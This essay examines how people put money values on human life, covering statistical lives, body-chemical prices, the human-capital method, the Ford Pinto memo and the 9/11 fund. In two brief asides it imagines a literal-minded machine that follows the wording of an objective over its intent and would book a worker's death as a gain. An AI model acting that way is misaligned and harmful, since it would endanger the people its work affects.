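# Putting a money value on a human life, and what a literal-minded machine would do with it

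## What it means to put a price on a life

People put money values on human life for practical reasons. A transport department has to decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost, and a court has to fix what a negligent driver owes to a victim's family. Both have to compare a death, or a chance of one, with a sum of money. The best-known figure of this kind is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Economists derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and government agencies around the world use it. It has always been controversial. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces it to a dispute over the lives of bomber crews between the US Air Force and the analysts it funded.

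Most such figures are produced for cost-benefit analysis, which adds up an action's gains and losses in money and compares the totals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, counts what people would pay for lower risks and other improvements as benefits, and the resources used to cut pollution as costs. A policy passes if its benefits exceed its costs. Some people usually still lose, but the idea is that the winners gain enough that they could, in principle, compensate the losers, though nobody requires them to. The EPA concedes that the test ignores who gains and who loses, and it lists ethical concerns and legal consistency among the other things policy-makers have to weigh. The philosopher John Broome goes further in *How to value a person's life* (2022). He wants traditional cost-benefit analysis abolished, partly because the economist Tibor Scitovsky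 showed in 1941 that it can recommend moving from one situation to another and then recommend moving back.

### Statistical lives and identified persons

A cost-benefit analysis of a safety measure rarely concerns particular people. Banzhaf gives the example of a city of one million people in which cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of an early death by 1 in 500,000. The city can expect two fewer early deaths, but nobody will ever be able to name the two people saved. Economists say the policy saves two statistical lives, where a statistical life is one expected death averted by lowering small risks across many people.

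An identified person, by contrast, is a known individual who will live or die depending on the choice. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2007) gives the examples of miners trapped underground and sailors in a stricken submarine, and remarks that the authorities in such cases rarely raise the cost of a rescue. But people treat small risks to themselves as ordinary spending decisions. When they buy a smoke alarm or decide against a safer, more expensive car, they weigh the added safety against other things the money could buy. Wolff calls the statistical life "an accounting fiction" that regulators piece together from many such decisions.

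Statistical deaths are still the deaths of real people. When Wolff wrote, about 3,500 people died on British roads each year, and he thought it a very safe bet that the next year's total would fall between 3,000 and 4,000. People knew roughly how many would die, but not who. Broome dislikes the word "statistical" because it suggests that such deaths matter less than others. In his view, a risk is bad only because of what it is a risk of, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as death. Setting fairness aside, exposing 10,000 similar people to that chance is then as bad as exposing one person to certain death. Broome agrees that it is fairer to spread a risk than to put it all on one person.

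### A guard for a dangerous machine

Consider a factory with 1,000 workers and a machine that can kill them. The owner could fit a guard, a barrier that keeps people away from the moving parts, at a cost of $1,000,000. Over the guard's working life each worker would face a 3 in 10,000 risk of death without it and a 1 in 10,000 risk with it. For the whole workforce this means:

- without the guard, 1,000 × 3/10,000 = 0.3 expected deaths;
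- with the guard, 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 expected deaths.

The guard therefore averts 0.2 expected deaths. If five identical factories each bought a guard, together they would spend $5 million, protect 5,000 workers and prevent one death on average. A single factory's guard will most likely prevent no deaths; the chance of that is roughly 82 percent if the workers' risks are independent of one another. Even if it does save someone, the owner will probably never learn who it was.

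Whether the guard is worth buying, on a cost-benefit test, depends on one more number. Call the money value of averting a death V. The benefit of the guard is then 0.2 × V, and the guard pays only if

0.2 × V > $1,000,000, or V > $5,000,000.

If a life is valued at $2 million, the benefit is $400,000 and the owner should keep the money. At $8 million, the benefit is $1,600,000 and the owner should buy the guard. A real analyst would also include other factors, such as the non-fatal injuries that a guard prevents (which would lower the break-even value) and any slowing of production (which would raise it). Even with these included, once the costs and risks are fixed, the decision depends on the value assigned to a life.

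Regulators do a similar calculation. Wolff describes a device that costs £1 million and saves two statistical lives, or £500,000 per life, which the regulator compares with its adopted value. He reports that British case law favoured safety by requiring the measure unless its cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, though he adds that it was controversial whether this test still applied. Under such a rule, an owner might have to fit the guard even if the official value were $4 million, because the cost would exceed the benefit by only a quarter. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service found in *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) that agencies sometimes calculated the break-even point, and that for some rules the size of the value could affect whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

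The dispute over the bomber crews also involved this number. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation that it funded, to find the mix of aircraft and atomic bombs that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union for a fixed budget. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations. They gave the crews' lives no weight because they could see no way to quantify them. They recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys, and accepting heavy losses. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Leaving out the value of the crews' lives favoured this plan because their deaths did not count against it. According to Banzhaf, other assumptions also favoured the propeller planes, including the idea that there would be time for only one strike, so the missing value doesn't explain the whole result.

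### Where the price comes from

The factory owner needs a value for V, and there are three ways to get one. The first, an old joke, is the body's material value, which is the market price of its elements, compounds or parts. The second, the human-capital method, uses the earnings that a death would cut off, discounted because money that arrives later is worth less today. Most regulators now favour the third, which is based on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain something, in this case a small reduction in the risk of death.

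These methods measure different things, so they need not agree, and the guard can pass on one and fail on another. They are also easy to confuse. Wolff points out that the geographer Jared Diamond wrongly explained an official American value as the cost of rearing and educating someone who dies before contributing to the economy. The value Diamond quotes is in the range found by willingness-to-pay studies. The older method, which counts lost production, typically gives a much lower figure.

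Part of the unease about all three prices comes from the word "value", which covers more than price. A thing has instrumental value as a means to something else, final value for its own sake, and intrinsic value because of its own nature, although many writers use "intrinsic value" loosely to mean final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, note that moral philosophers traditionally saw no real difference between final and intrinsic value. But the two may differ. Someone might treasure a dead parent's handwriting for its own sake, yet do so because of who wrote it, which is a fact about the handwriting's history and not its nature.

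The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) distinguishes means from ends by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Eventually there is no further reason to give, and the last thing named is good in itself. Life comes first on the philosopher William Frankena's long list of such goods. Earnings would not belong on any such list, since money is good for what it buys. A price based on earnings or materials therefore captures at most a person's usefulness. Willingness to pay is harder to classify, because a worker may well pay for safety only because she wants to go on living, but the amount she pays also depends on how much money she has.

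### Three questions about a death

Suppose that the factory owner settles on a value of $8 million and buys the guard. Saying that the owner has decided what a worker's life is worth would treat three separate questions as one: what someone loses when a person dies, how much should be spent to prevent a death, and what would make it permissible to cause one.

A person who dies loses the rest of their life, and Broome suggests, as a default, measuring that loss by the total wellbeing they would have had in the missing years. Other people lose something too. Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, points out that the dominant approaches count only the value of a life to the person living it and ignore the effects on everyone else. Survival can even be good for the person and bad for others. Wolff mentions people who are too old to produce anything and who need medical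 care, so that in purely financial terms their survival is a burden on others, although a lower risk of dying still benefits them.

How much to spend on preventing a death depends partly on facts unrelated to how bad the death would be. If another device averts the same 0.2 expected deaths for $300,000, the owner should buy that one, even though the workers are no less valuable than before. A figure for small risks also doesn't settle what to do in an emergency. The EPA says explicitly that its figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. An owner who turned down the guard because the official value was $4 million could still spend $6 million to free a worker trapped in the machine. Somebody who shares Broome's view of risk will ask whether those choices are consistent, which is a fair question that the calculation for the guard doesn't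 answer.

A price on a life is even further from being permission to take it. If somebody offered the owner $10 million to let the machine kill one named worker, the offer would exceed a value of $8 million by $2 million, but hardly anyone would think that this made the killing permissible. The $8 million came from a decision about reducing small risks to the people who face them, and it doesn't reflect what the worker has agreed to or has a right to refuse. A human owner knows this without being told, but a literal-minded machine, which delivers what was asked for rather than what was meant, might not. Moral theories differ on how far permission depends on value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a basic form of consequentialism on which an act is right or wrong solely according to whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of the alternatives. Many other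 theories treat consequences as only one factor. Even a strict consequentialist needs to know the intrinsic value of the outcome, and a price in dollars is at best a rough guide to that.

Much of the dispute over pricing lives comes from confusing these questions, and the terminology hasn't helped. Banzhaf reports the economist Trudy Ann Cameron's complaint that the public takes "value" to mean intrinsic worth and "lives" to mean actual lives, when economists mean money and risks. The EPA worried that its own vocabulary brought to mind a mugger demanding "Your money or your life", and proposed to speak of the value of mortality risk instead, without changing the theory or data.

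A recent dispute shows how quickly people move from asking whether to put a dollar figure on health benefits to asking what a life is worth. In a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency argued the old figures had conveyed more certainty than they deserved, and said it would still quantify the emissions cuts. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* quotes the Stanford economist Marshall Burke as saying that the administration now put "zero value on human life". An EPA spokesperson, Brigit Hirsch, replied that declining to attach a dollar figure was like declining to put a price tag on clean air: "Dollars and cents don't define their worth."

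Hirsch may be right about worth, but Burke was complaining about spending. If an analysis gives the costs to industry in dollars but not the deaths, a reader who looks only at the money will miss the deaths. The critics' slogan has the opposite fault, because omitting the figure is not the same as declaring lives worthless. Nor does the omission automatically decide the rule. Mondaq notes that the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so the missing figure does not by itself make a standard unlawful.

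Some of the disagreement would remain even if every misunderstanding were cleared up. Large engineering projects often kill some of the people who build them, and Broome thinks that some of these projects are still worthwhile. Traditional cost-benefit analysis could not easily justify them, because it valued a harm by the compensation that the victim would accept, and probably no sum would compensate someone for dying. Broome thinks that economists began valuing risks to avoid this result, when they should have stopped using compensation as the measure. If he is right, anyone who prices a small risk has implicitly priced a death as well, whatever the figure is called. He also thinks that it can be wrong to do the most good. For example, a health service that cannot treat everyone might do more good by treating only patients who are otherwise healthy, but Broome thinks that it should not,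 because that would be too unfair to the rest.

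## The price of the body as chemicals and parts

The lowest value that the factory owner could choose for V treats a worker as raw material. To find it, take the worker's body mass, multiply it by each element's share of the body, multiply each of those weights by the element's price per kilogram, and add up the results:

material value = M × (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …)

Here M is the body mass, and s and p are the share and the price of each element.

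Chemists largely agree on each element's share of body weight. The table gives weights for a 70 kg adult, and all except potassium's are based on a list credited to the US Bureau of Chemistry and Soils on a blog page, *We're made of cheap stuff*. The bureau's share for potassium would mean 245 grams, but the table uses the figure of about 142 grams given by the Davidson Institute, the educational arm of Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science.

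The prices are much less settled. In 2013 the Royal Society of Chemistry calculated the cost of buying all the elements in the actor Benedict Cumberbatch in their purest forms. Bill Bryson reports the results in *How to Build a Human*. Science Focus' *Experts worked out what it would cost to build a human* instead prices the cheapest ordinary sources. The table gives the published costs for bodies of roughly this size.

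| Element | Share of mass | Weight in a 70 kg adult | Cost in the purest form (Bryson) | Cost from ordinary sources (Science Focus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 65% | 45.5 kg | £8.90 | almost nothing, from water |
| Carbon | 18% | 12.6 kg | £44,300 | £56, as charcoal |
| Hydrogen | 10% | 7 kg | just over £16 | almost nothing, from water |
| Nitrogen | 3% | 2.1 kg | £0.27 | £23, as fertiliser |
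| Calcium | 1.5% | 1.05 kg | £47,000 with phosphorus and potassium | £10–15 with all remaining elements |
| Phosphorus | 1% | 0.7 kg | (see calcium) | (see calcium) |
| Potassium | 0.2% | 0.14 kg | (see calcium) | (see calcium) |

The cost of the carbon in a human body depends on which price is used. Bryson's figure comes to about £3,250 a kilogram, or about £41,000 for the body's 12.6 kg. Carbon from charcoal costs about £4.30 a kilogram, or £54 for the same weight.

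### Why the totals disagree

Bryson's total for the elements in a human body is £96,546.79, or $151,578.46 in the American edition reproduced in (Roughly) Daily's *The body is our general medium for having a world*. Science Focus values the same elements at less than £100. The extra money in Bryson's total pays for purity. About 95 percent of it comes from carbon, calcium, phosphorus and potassium, which are not rare but are expensive to separate from other substances and keep pure.

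Potassium is the clearest case, accounting for $142 of the Davidson Institute's total of just under $200 for the whole body, at about $1,000 a kilogram. That price fits the purified metal, which catches fire in water. The body holds its potassium as ions dissolved in its fluids, and ordinary potassium salts are cheap enough to spread on fields. *The $46 Million Man* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2003) summarises a calculation by *Wired* magazine that put the body's potassium at $5.95 and all its elements at $17.18. If the institute had used the lower potassium price, its total would have dropped to about $60.

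People made the same mistake with calcium more than a century ago. *Skeleton Market*, a newspaper article probably from the 1890s, values the nearly four pounds of calcium in a man's skeleton at $300 an ounce, which was the price of the isolated metal. That made the skeleton worth about $18,000, "if it could be separated". The same article gives the price of an actual human skeleton, cleaned and wired together, as $40. (A gorilla's cost $300, because gorilla skeletons were harder to come by.)

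The phrase "if it could be separated" matters because a seller would have to pay to extract the elements, so a body would earn less than the cost of buying 70 kg of pure elements. The Stratford Evening Post's *Value of a Human Body* (1913) quotes a German analyst's figure of £1 11s 3d for a 150-pound person, along with a medical journal's objection that putting the body to any use would cost more than that. If the objection is right, a body sold as elements has a negative net value.

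### The 98-cent man

The most famous total is 98 cents. *Chemicals in Average Human Body Worth Less Than a Dollar* (2015), a blog post that collects early versions of the estimate, quotes it from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for May 1922. The journal was summarising Georgine Luden's article in *Endocrinology* from the previous November, which quoted an estimate by "a big industrial company" that the journal did not name. The estimate listed enough fat for seven bars of soap, enough iron for a medium-sized nail, enough lime to whitewash a chicken coop, enough phosphorus for 2,200 match-tips, and enough sulphur to rid a dog of fleas.

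Much of the list is older than the price. The German analyst's 1913 version already included the chicken house, the nail and exactly 2,200 matches, but his total was worth about $7.60 at the exchange rate of the time. Both versions count fat and sugar, which are compounds, so neither is strictly a price for elements.

In February 1924 Time reported that C. A. Pierle, of Canyon, Texas, had analysed the body of a 150-pound man and found that a drugstore would sell the elements for 98 cents. Two weeks later, in *Ninety-Eight Cents*, the magazine admitted that Pierle had never analysed such a body. He had made the remarks in passing during a talk on ethics to a college club. So the best-known scientific source for the figure had done no analysis, and no one has traced a published analysis by the company behind the 1922 version.

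Doctors and preachers quoted the sum less for its accuracy than to argue that a person is worth more than the body's chemicals. The surgeon Charles Mayo used it in a speech to boys about drink, telling them that the brain was what counted. Time reported that Allan Craig, addressing the American College of Surgeons in 1926, contrasted the 98 cents with "the spirit within him". An insultingly small sum suited a sermon best, which may be why it stayed near a dollar for so long. A birthday card from 1975 still gave 97 cents. American consumer prices have risen roughly twentyfold since the early 1920s, so inflation could raise 98 cents to about $20, far short of $150,000.

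### Molecules, organs and the market in parts

The birthday card belonged to Harold Morowitz, a biophysicist at Yale. Morowitz (1976), in *The Six Million Dollar Man*, recalls thinking that if the materials of a body cost only 97 cents, then the biochemical supply companies were cheating his colleagues. He began listing catalogue prices for the body's ingredients as molecules. Haemoglobin was $2.95 a gram, crystalline insulin $47.50, human DNA $768, and an enzyme called acetate kinase $8,860. Later writers cite the essay for the conclusion that almost all the expense lies in how the matter is organised.

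This is plainly right as a reply to the 98-cent figure. Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen are cheap, but insulin, which consists of little else, is expensive. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *(Small) Molecules of Life* goes further and treats the difference between the two kinds of total as a rough measure of the chemical information in the body's molecules.

Catalogue price is a very rough measure of how organised a molecule is. Haemoglobin and acetate kinase are both proteins, long chains of amino acids folded into a working shape, and nobody thinks one is 3,000 times as organised as the other. Haemoglobin is cheap because blood is plentiful. Prices also fall while the molecules stay the same. By 2003, according to Pharmaceutical Executive, all the insulin in a body was worth $23.52. The magazine's editor, Patrick Clinton, looked forward to the day when the rest of his body would be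 just as cheap, because that would mean companies had learned to make its substances easily. So a catalogue price depends on how hard a molecule is to obtain that year, and its organisation is only one possible reason for the difficulty.

*Wired* produced the highest of the well-known totals. Its writer Patrick Di Justo priced more than 50 parts and substances and arrived at $45,618,575.82. The organs that most people would think of first contribute very little:

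- two lungs at $58,200 each, two kidneys at $91,400 for the pair, a heart at $57,000 and a liver at $54,100 come to $318,900, or 0.7 percent of the total;
- bone marrow ($23 million), DNA ($9.7 million) and antibodies ($7.3 million) come to $40 million, or nearly 90 percent.

*Multi-million human body garage sale* (Harris, 2011) explains that the marrow figure comes from multiplying 1,000 grams by $23,000 a gram. This applies the price of small amounts to a whole kilogram, as if buyers would keep paying it however much came on the market. Di Justo also assumed that every gram could be recovered at no cost, which Clinton called cheating "a bit". Some of the items also rule each other out. For example, a surgeon cannot transplant a heart after a chemist has broken up its cells to extract the DNA.

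The Rumpus' *How Much is Your Body Worth?* (2011) reports that Scott Carney, who investigated the underground market in body parts for his book *The Red Market*, valued his own body at about $250,000. That is about 0.5% of *Wired*'s total and close to its subtotal for the organs.

The law prohibits most of these sales. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to buy or sell a human organ for transplant, and its definition of an organ includes bone marrow, the largest item on *Wired*'s list. A federal appeals court later ruled that the ban does not cover marrow stem cells collected from the bloodstream. Companies may also pay people for blood plasma, which the body soon replaces. Britain bans the sale of organs for transplant too, while Iran lets people sell a kidney under a regulated scheme. Project Syndicate's *The Business of Bodies* mentions other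 commercial uses of tissue, including cell lines grown from blood and artificial skin made from the foreskins of infants. The legal market mostly deals in things that a living person can spare.

### The guard at $200 a life

The guard costs $1,000,000 and is expected to prevent 0.2 deaths. If a life is worth $200, the benefit is 0.2 × $200 = $40, and the owner should keep the money. If a life is worth 98 cents, the benefit is about 20 cents. Even Bryson's figure of $151,578 for the purest ingredients raises the benefit to only about $30,000.

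Molecular prices reverse the result. The six million dollars in Morowitz's title would make the benefit $1.2 million, and *Wired*'s total would make it about $9.1 million, so the guard would pass easily. An owner who thinks workers' lives are worth protecting would still be mistaken to settle on one of these figures, because the calculation is wrong in the same way whether the total is $200 or $45 million.

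A cost-benefit analysis should credit the guard with the losses it prevents, so V has to measure what is lost when a worker dies. That loss is the worker's life, including all the years she would have gone on to have, and none of it appears in the table of elements. The sum covers only the value of the body's material, which remains after death. The day after a fatal accident, the worker's body contains the same 12.6 kg of carbon and 142 grams of potassium as the day before, and at first most of the same molecules.

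Taken literally, the method doesn't even support the $40. If death leaves the materials intact, then preventing a death saves no materials, and the guard's benefit is zero. It may be worse than zero, because a living worker's potassium is not for sale, and neither is her heart. If her body's materials are worth anything to anyone else, they become available only when she dies, so an owner who counted nothing but material value would have to enter her death as a gain, less the cost of extraction. The $40 would then belong among the guard's costs. On *Wired*'s assumptions the guard would waste $9.1 million in parts. (A machine whose objective called only for atoms would do its accounts in just this way.)

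An obvious fix is to add the cost of assembling the materials. Science Focus points out that synthesising the body's molecules from raw elements would cost far more than the elements do, and Bryson observes that all the cleverest people who have ever lived could not together make one living cell. The cost of assembly therefore has no finite value at present, and an owner who used it would have to buy every safety device on the market, whatever the price.

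Suppose, though, that engineers could build an exact copy of a dead worker for $3 million. For a broken machine, the cost of a replacement is a sensible measure of the loss, because the owner wants a machine that does the job and doesn't care which one. But if the engineers built the copy while the worker was still alive, there would be two people, and killing her would still harm her even though the copy could take over her shift. Her family might well not see the copy as a replacement either. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that having an exact replica could be about as good as ordinary survival, and if he was right, the copy would be worth a great deal to her. Even so, the $3 million would be the cost of undoing her death, not a measure of how bad it was, just as someone who dies of a snakebite for lack of a $50 antivenom loses much more than $50.

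Pricing a body by the kilogram also has the odd result that a 100 kg worker is worth twice as much as a 50 kg worker, while two workers of the same weight are worth the same, however else they differ. In a London lecture in 1931, F. E. Lawson applied his price of five shillings to any man of ten stone, "whether the village idiot or an Einstein", according to the Hokitika Guardian's *The Human Body* (1931). Thomas Edison, whom the Davidson Institute quotes, thought a price should reflect the difference between two such men. He said a man was worth a couple of dollars a day from the neck down and "anything that his brain can produce" from the neck up.

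## The price of a person as an earner

Edison's couple of dollars a day is a wage, and economists priced lives by wages long before they asked what people would pay for safety. A review of the field, *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, gives the steps of this older approach, the human-capital method: take average earnings at each age, multiply them by the chance of surviving to that age, discount the result to the present, and add up all the ages. In symbols,

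V = S₁E₁/(1 + r) + S₂E₂/(1 + r)² + S₃E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here E is what the person would earn each year from now on, S is the chance that she lives to earn it, and r is the discount rate.

Suppose each worker in the factory earns $60,000 a year, has 30 years of work left and is certain to live through them unless the machine kills her. Discounted at 3 percent, the standard American rate since 1996, the first year's pay is worth about $58,300 today and the thirtieth year's about $24,700. All 30 years of pay are worth about $1.18 million. The guard averts 0.2 expected deaths, so its benefit is about $235,000. That is less than a quarter of its cost, so the owner should refuse it.

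A different discount rate would not change the decision. Countries use standard rates from 1.5 to 5 percent, which would put the worker's value between $1.44 million and $920,000. Even with no discounting, 30 years' pay is $1.8 million and the guard's benefit is $360,000. Higher pay would change the decision. At 3 percent, the guard breaks even when the workers earn about $255,000 a year. An owner who followed the method would buy the guard for 1,000 surgeons and refuse it for 1,000 machinists, although it would prevent the same number of deaths in both groups.

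The method also puts a higher value on men than on women, and on people in rich countries than on people in poor ones. *Lost productivity due to premature mortality in developed and emerging countries* lists wages and rates of paid work for five countries. Multiplying the two gives an average of about $30,500 a year for an American man and $20,100 for an American woman. In Egypt the woman's figure is about a quarter of the man's, mainly because 16 percent of women were in the paid workforce, compared with 48 percent of men.

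Many of the others were cooking, cleaning and looking after relatives, work that a household would otherwise have to pay somebody to do. *The cost of lost productivity due to premature cancer-related mortality*, a study of Ireland, includes an alternative estimate that prices this work at the market rate for an equivalent service. This estimate narrows the gap but still values a mother's time with her child at roughly what a childminder would charge.

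### Earnings less upkeep

One version of the method subtracts what people would have spent on themselves. The Victorian statistician William Farr did this for farm labourers in Norfolk. According to an 1876 newspaper item in Papers Past, an archive of old New Zealand newspapers, he valued a labourer's child at £5 at birth and £56 at the age of five. The value peaked at £246 at 25, then fell to £138 at 55 and £1 at 70. At 80 it was minus £41, because the labourer still consumed but produced almost nothing.

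Farr used figures like these to show how much money disease was costing the country and to argue for healthier cities, not to argue against keeping Norfolk's 80-year-olds alive. But the formula gives a negative value to anyone expected to consume more than they earn. If the factory worker spends $40,000 of her $60,000 on herself, her net value is about $392,000, and the guard's benefit drops to $78,000. A retired person who earns nothing and will consume $20,000 a year for another 15 years has a net value of about minus $239,000. The life of someone whose disability keeps them out of paid work is valued at zero if only earnings are counted, and below zero if consumption is subtracted.

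A safety device that protects 1,000 such pensioners and, like the guard, averts 0.2 expected deaths would have a benefit of about minus $48,000. A retirement home that followed the formula would therefore have to refuse the device even if it were free.

### Early deaths as public savings

*Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000) did similar accounts for a whole country, counting only money that the state received or spent. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little produced it for the Czech affiliate of the tobacco company Philip Morris, and it became public in July 2001. It concluded that smoking had left the country's public finances 5,815 million crowns (about $150 million) better off in 1999. Among the "positive effects" it listed 1,193 million crowns that the state had saved because smokers died early. Most of this was health care (968 million), followed by pensions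 (196 million) and housing for the elderly (28 million). The saving comes to about $1,400 for each of the 22,000 deaths that the study attributed to smoking.

Eva Kralikova, a Czech public health leader quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, replied that by this logic the government's best policy would be "to kill all people on the day of their retirement". Philip Morris apologised later that month, admitting to "terrible judgment as well as a complete and unacceptable disregard of basic human values", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris Apologizes for Smokers Report*. CBS News' *Philip Morris Admits 'Terrible Mistake'* reported that the study had been part of a lobbying effort against stricter cigarette rules, and that the company cancelled plans for similar studies in four other countries.

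On the consultants' central estimate, early deaths left the state slightly worse off, because it saved 1,193 million crowns but lost 1,367 million in income tax that the dead would have paid. The surplus came from about 20,270 million crowns in taxes and duties. Some coverage got this wrong, including *Tobacco company claims that smokers help the economy* (Kmietowicz, 2001), which attributed the whole surplus to early deaths. The consultants also warned that they had left out the private costs of smoking, and that nobody could conclude from their figures whether smoking was good or bad for society.

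Kralikova's point still holds after the correction, because the lost income tax comes from smokers who die while still of working age. When a smoker dies after retiring, the accounts show savings and no loss. Retired people therefore had a negative value to the state in these accounts, though critics complained only that the study implied they had no value to society.

### Ford's $11 repair

The most notorious calculation of this kind comes from the Ford Motor Company. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of selling a small car, the Pinto, with a fuel tank that it knew to be dangerous. The article claimed that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis, with a dollar value on human life, said that making them sooner wouldn't pay. The evidence that became famous was a memorandum from 1973 about fires caused by leaking fuel.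 Mother Jones (1977) printed its figures:

| Item | Number | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of modifying cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

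The repair would have cost nearly three times as much as it would have saved. Many people took the table as proof that Ford had secretly decided it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn and pay off their families.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, debunked this legend in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". His findings are summarised by WardsAuto, a motor industry publication, and by *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* on Overlawyered, a blog hostile to excessive litigation. The memorandum covered all American cars and light trucks, not just the Pinto. It dealt with fuel that leaks when a vehicle rolls over, whereas the Pinto's reputation came from rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a new rule on fuel systems, and the calculation didn't include what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. The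 $200,000 was the regulator's own value for a death and consisted almost entirely of lost future earnings.

Some of this was visible from the start. Mother Jones's heading above the figures mentions the rollover test, and the figures cover 12.5 million vehicles, far more than the roughly two million Pintos the magazine said were on the road. Schwartz's correction shows that the memorandum was an argument to a regulator in the regulator's own terms. It doesn't show that the Pinto was safe or that Ford was right to oppose the rule.

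Jurors tend to punish companies for doing such calculations at all, but Ford's also had a more ordinary weakness, because it valued each death at what the victim would have earned. The repair would have broken even at about $690,000 per death, with everything else unchanged. If the official value Ford used understated what preventing a death was worth, the government had made that mistake first.

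### What courts pay for

Unlike most regulators, courts still use lost earnings, because a wrongful-death award of this kind is meant to replace the money that has stopped coming in. Until 1846, English law generally gave a family no claim for a relative's death. The Fatal Accidents Act of that year let close relatives recover what the death had cost them, and American states passed similar laws. It makes sense to subtract what the dead person would have spent on herself, since her children would never have received that money. Nobody has to believe that the award equals the person's worth. The same is true of the £200 that an employer pays two parents after their son's death in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw".

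Some American courts also allow hedonic damages, which compensate for the lost enjoyment of life. Economists testifying for families have estimated these by subtracting the victim's earnings from a willingness-to-pay value. With a value of $8 million and earnings of $1.18 million, that would leave about $6.8 million. Many judges have refused to admit such testimony, and most states don't allow hedonic damages when the victim has died. One difficulty is that the person who lost the enjoyment can't receive the money.

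An award that is right for the survivors can still be a bad guide to prevention. If the factory owner expects to pay $1.18 million for each death, the guard would save $235,000 in expected damages. An owner who cared only about money would leave the machine unguarded, pay the families for any deaths, and expect to come out $765,000 ahead. The damages would replace the families' lost income but would not compensate the workers who died.

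### The September 11 fund

The American government used the human-capital method on a large scale after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Eleven days later, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead, who gave up the right to sue for damages if they filed a claim. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran it. *Final Report*, by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, explains that the fund started with a victim's past earnings and subtracted taxes and the victim's own consumption. The fund then projected the rest over an average working life, with pay rises and a small deduction for the risk of unemployment, and discounted the total.

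The strict formula would have produced some awards that were hard to defend to a family. Low earners often consume more than they earn, because some of their needs are met from other sources, so their families might have received nothing for lost income. Feinberg's office reduced the deduction for consumption so that every family would get something. It applied men's figures for working life and pay rises to everyone, because women's working lives were shorter and their rises smaller. For children and students, it generally assumed the average American wage. For homemakers and retired people, it calculated the cost of replacing their cooking, cleaning, child care and repairs.

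On top of lost earnings, the fund added a standard $250,000 for each victim's suffering and lost enjoyment of life, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant. It used standard amounts because the officials could not justify saying that one victim had suffered more than another. Of the families, 97 percent took part, and the average award for a death was more than $2 million. JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004) gives a range from a guaranteed minimum of $250,000 to over $8 million, without separating deaths from injuries.

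Many families saw the differences as a judgement on the people they had lost. Feinberg describes a fireman's widow asking why she would get less than a stockbroker's widow when her husband had died a hero: "Why are you demeaning the value of his life?" Others objected that the fund deducted life insurance and similar payments, which reduced the total by about 29 percent. The deduction is reasonable if the aim is to replace lost money, because an insured family has less to replace, but it would make no sense if the aim were to value the victim, because having insurance doesn't make a death any less bad.

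Feinberg came to think that a future fund might do better to pay every family the same, because equal payments would be quicker to calculate and less divisive. He accepted that critics could call them "rough justice", since the same sum would mean much more to a waiter's family than to a banker's. The law professor Anthony Sebok, in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* (2004), replied that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. The highest earners' families had the most to gain from going to court. Cantor Fitzgerald, a bond-trading firm that had employed some of those earners, was already complaining that the awards were too low. According to FindLaw, the firm argued that Congress had meant to give each family what a New York jury would have awarded.

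Which of them is right depends on what the fund was for. The limits Congress placed on lawsuits against the airlines suggest that it wanted to keep families out of court. If so, the payments had to bear some relation to what a court would award. But Feinberg justified having a special fund for these victims, and none for those of the Oklahoma City bombing, by saying that it expressed the whole nation's grief. If that was its purpose, it is hard to see why a stockbroker's family should have received more than a fireman's.

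### Usefulness to other people

The human-capital method is a sound way to estimate how much poorer a death will leave other people. A court can use it to provide for children, a firm to insure itself against the loss of its chief engineer, and a health ministry to estimate how much output a disease costs. Researchers still use it this way. *Lost Futures*, for example, applies it to suicides in Türkiye between 2012 and 2023. The method can estimate this one cost of a death quite well from only wages, employment rates and life tables, without asking people awkward questions about what they would pay to stay alive.

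It goes wrong when that one cost is used in place of all the others. The version that subtracts consumption measures how much more a person produces than she consumes. A slave-owner would have done much the same sum before a purchase, subtracting the cost of food and lodging from the value of the work he expected. The magazine quoted in the 1876 newspaper item openly made a similar comparison, introducing Farr's figures with the remark that man could be valued as a "working or domestic animal".

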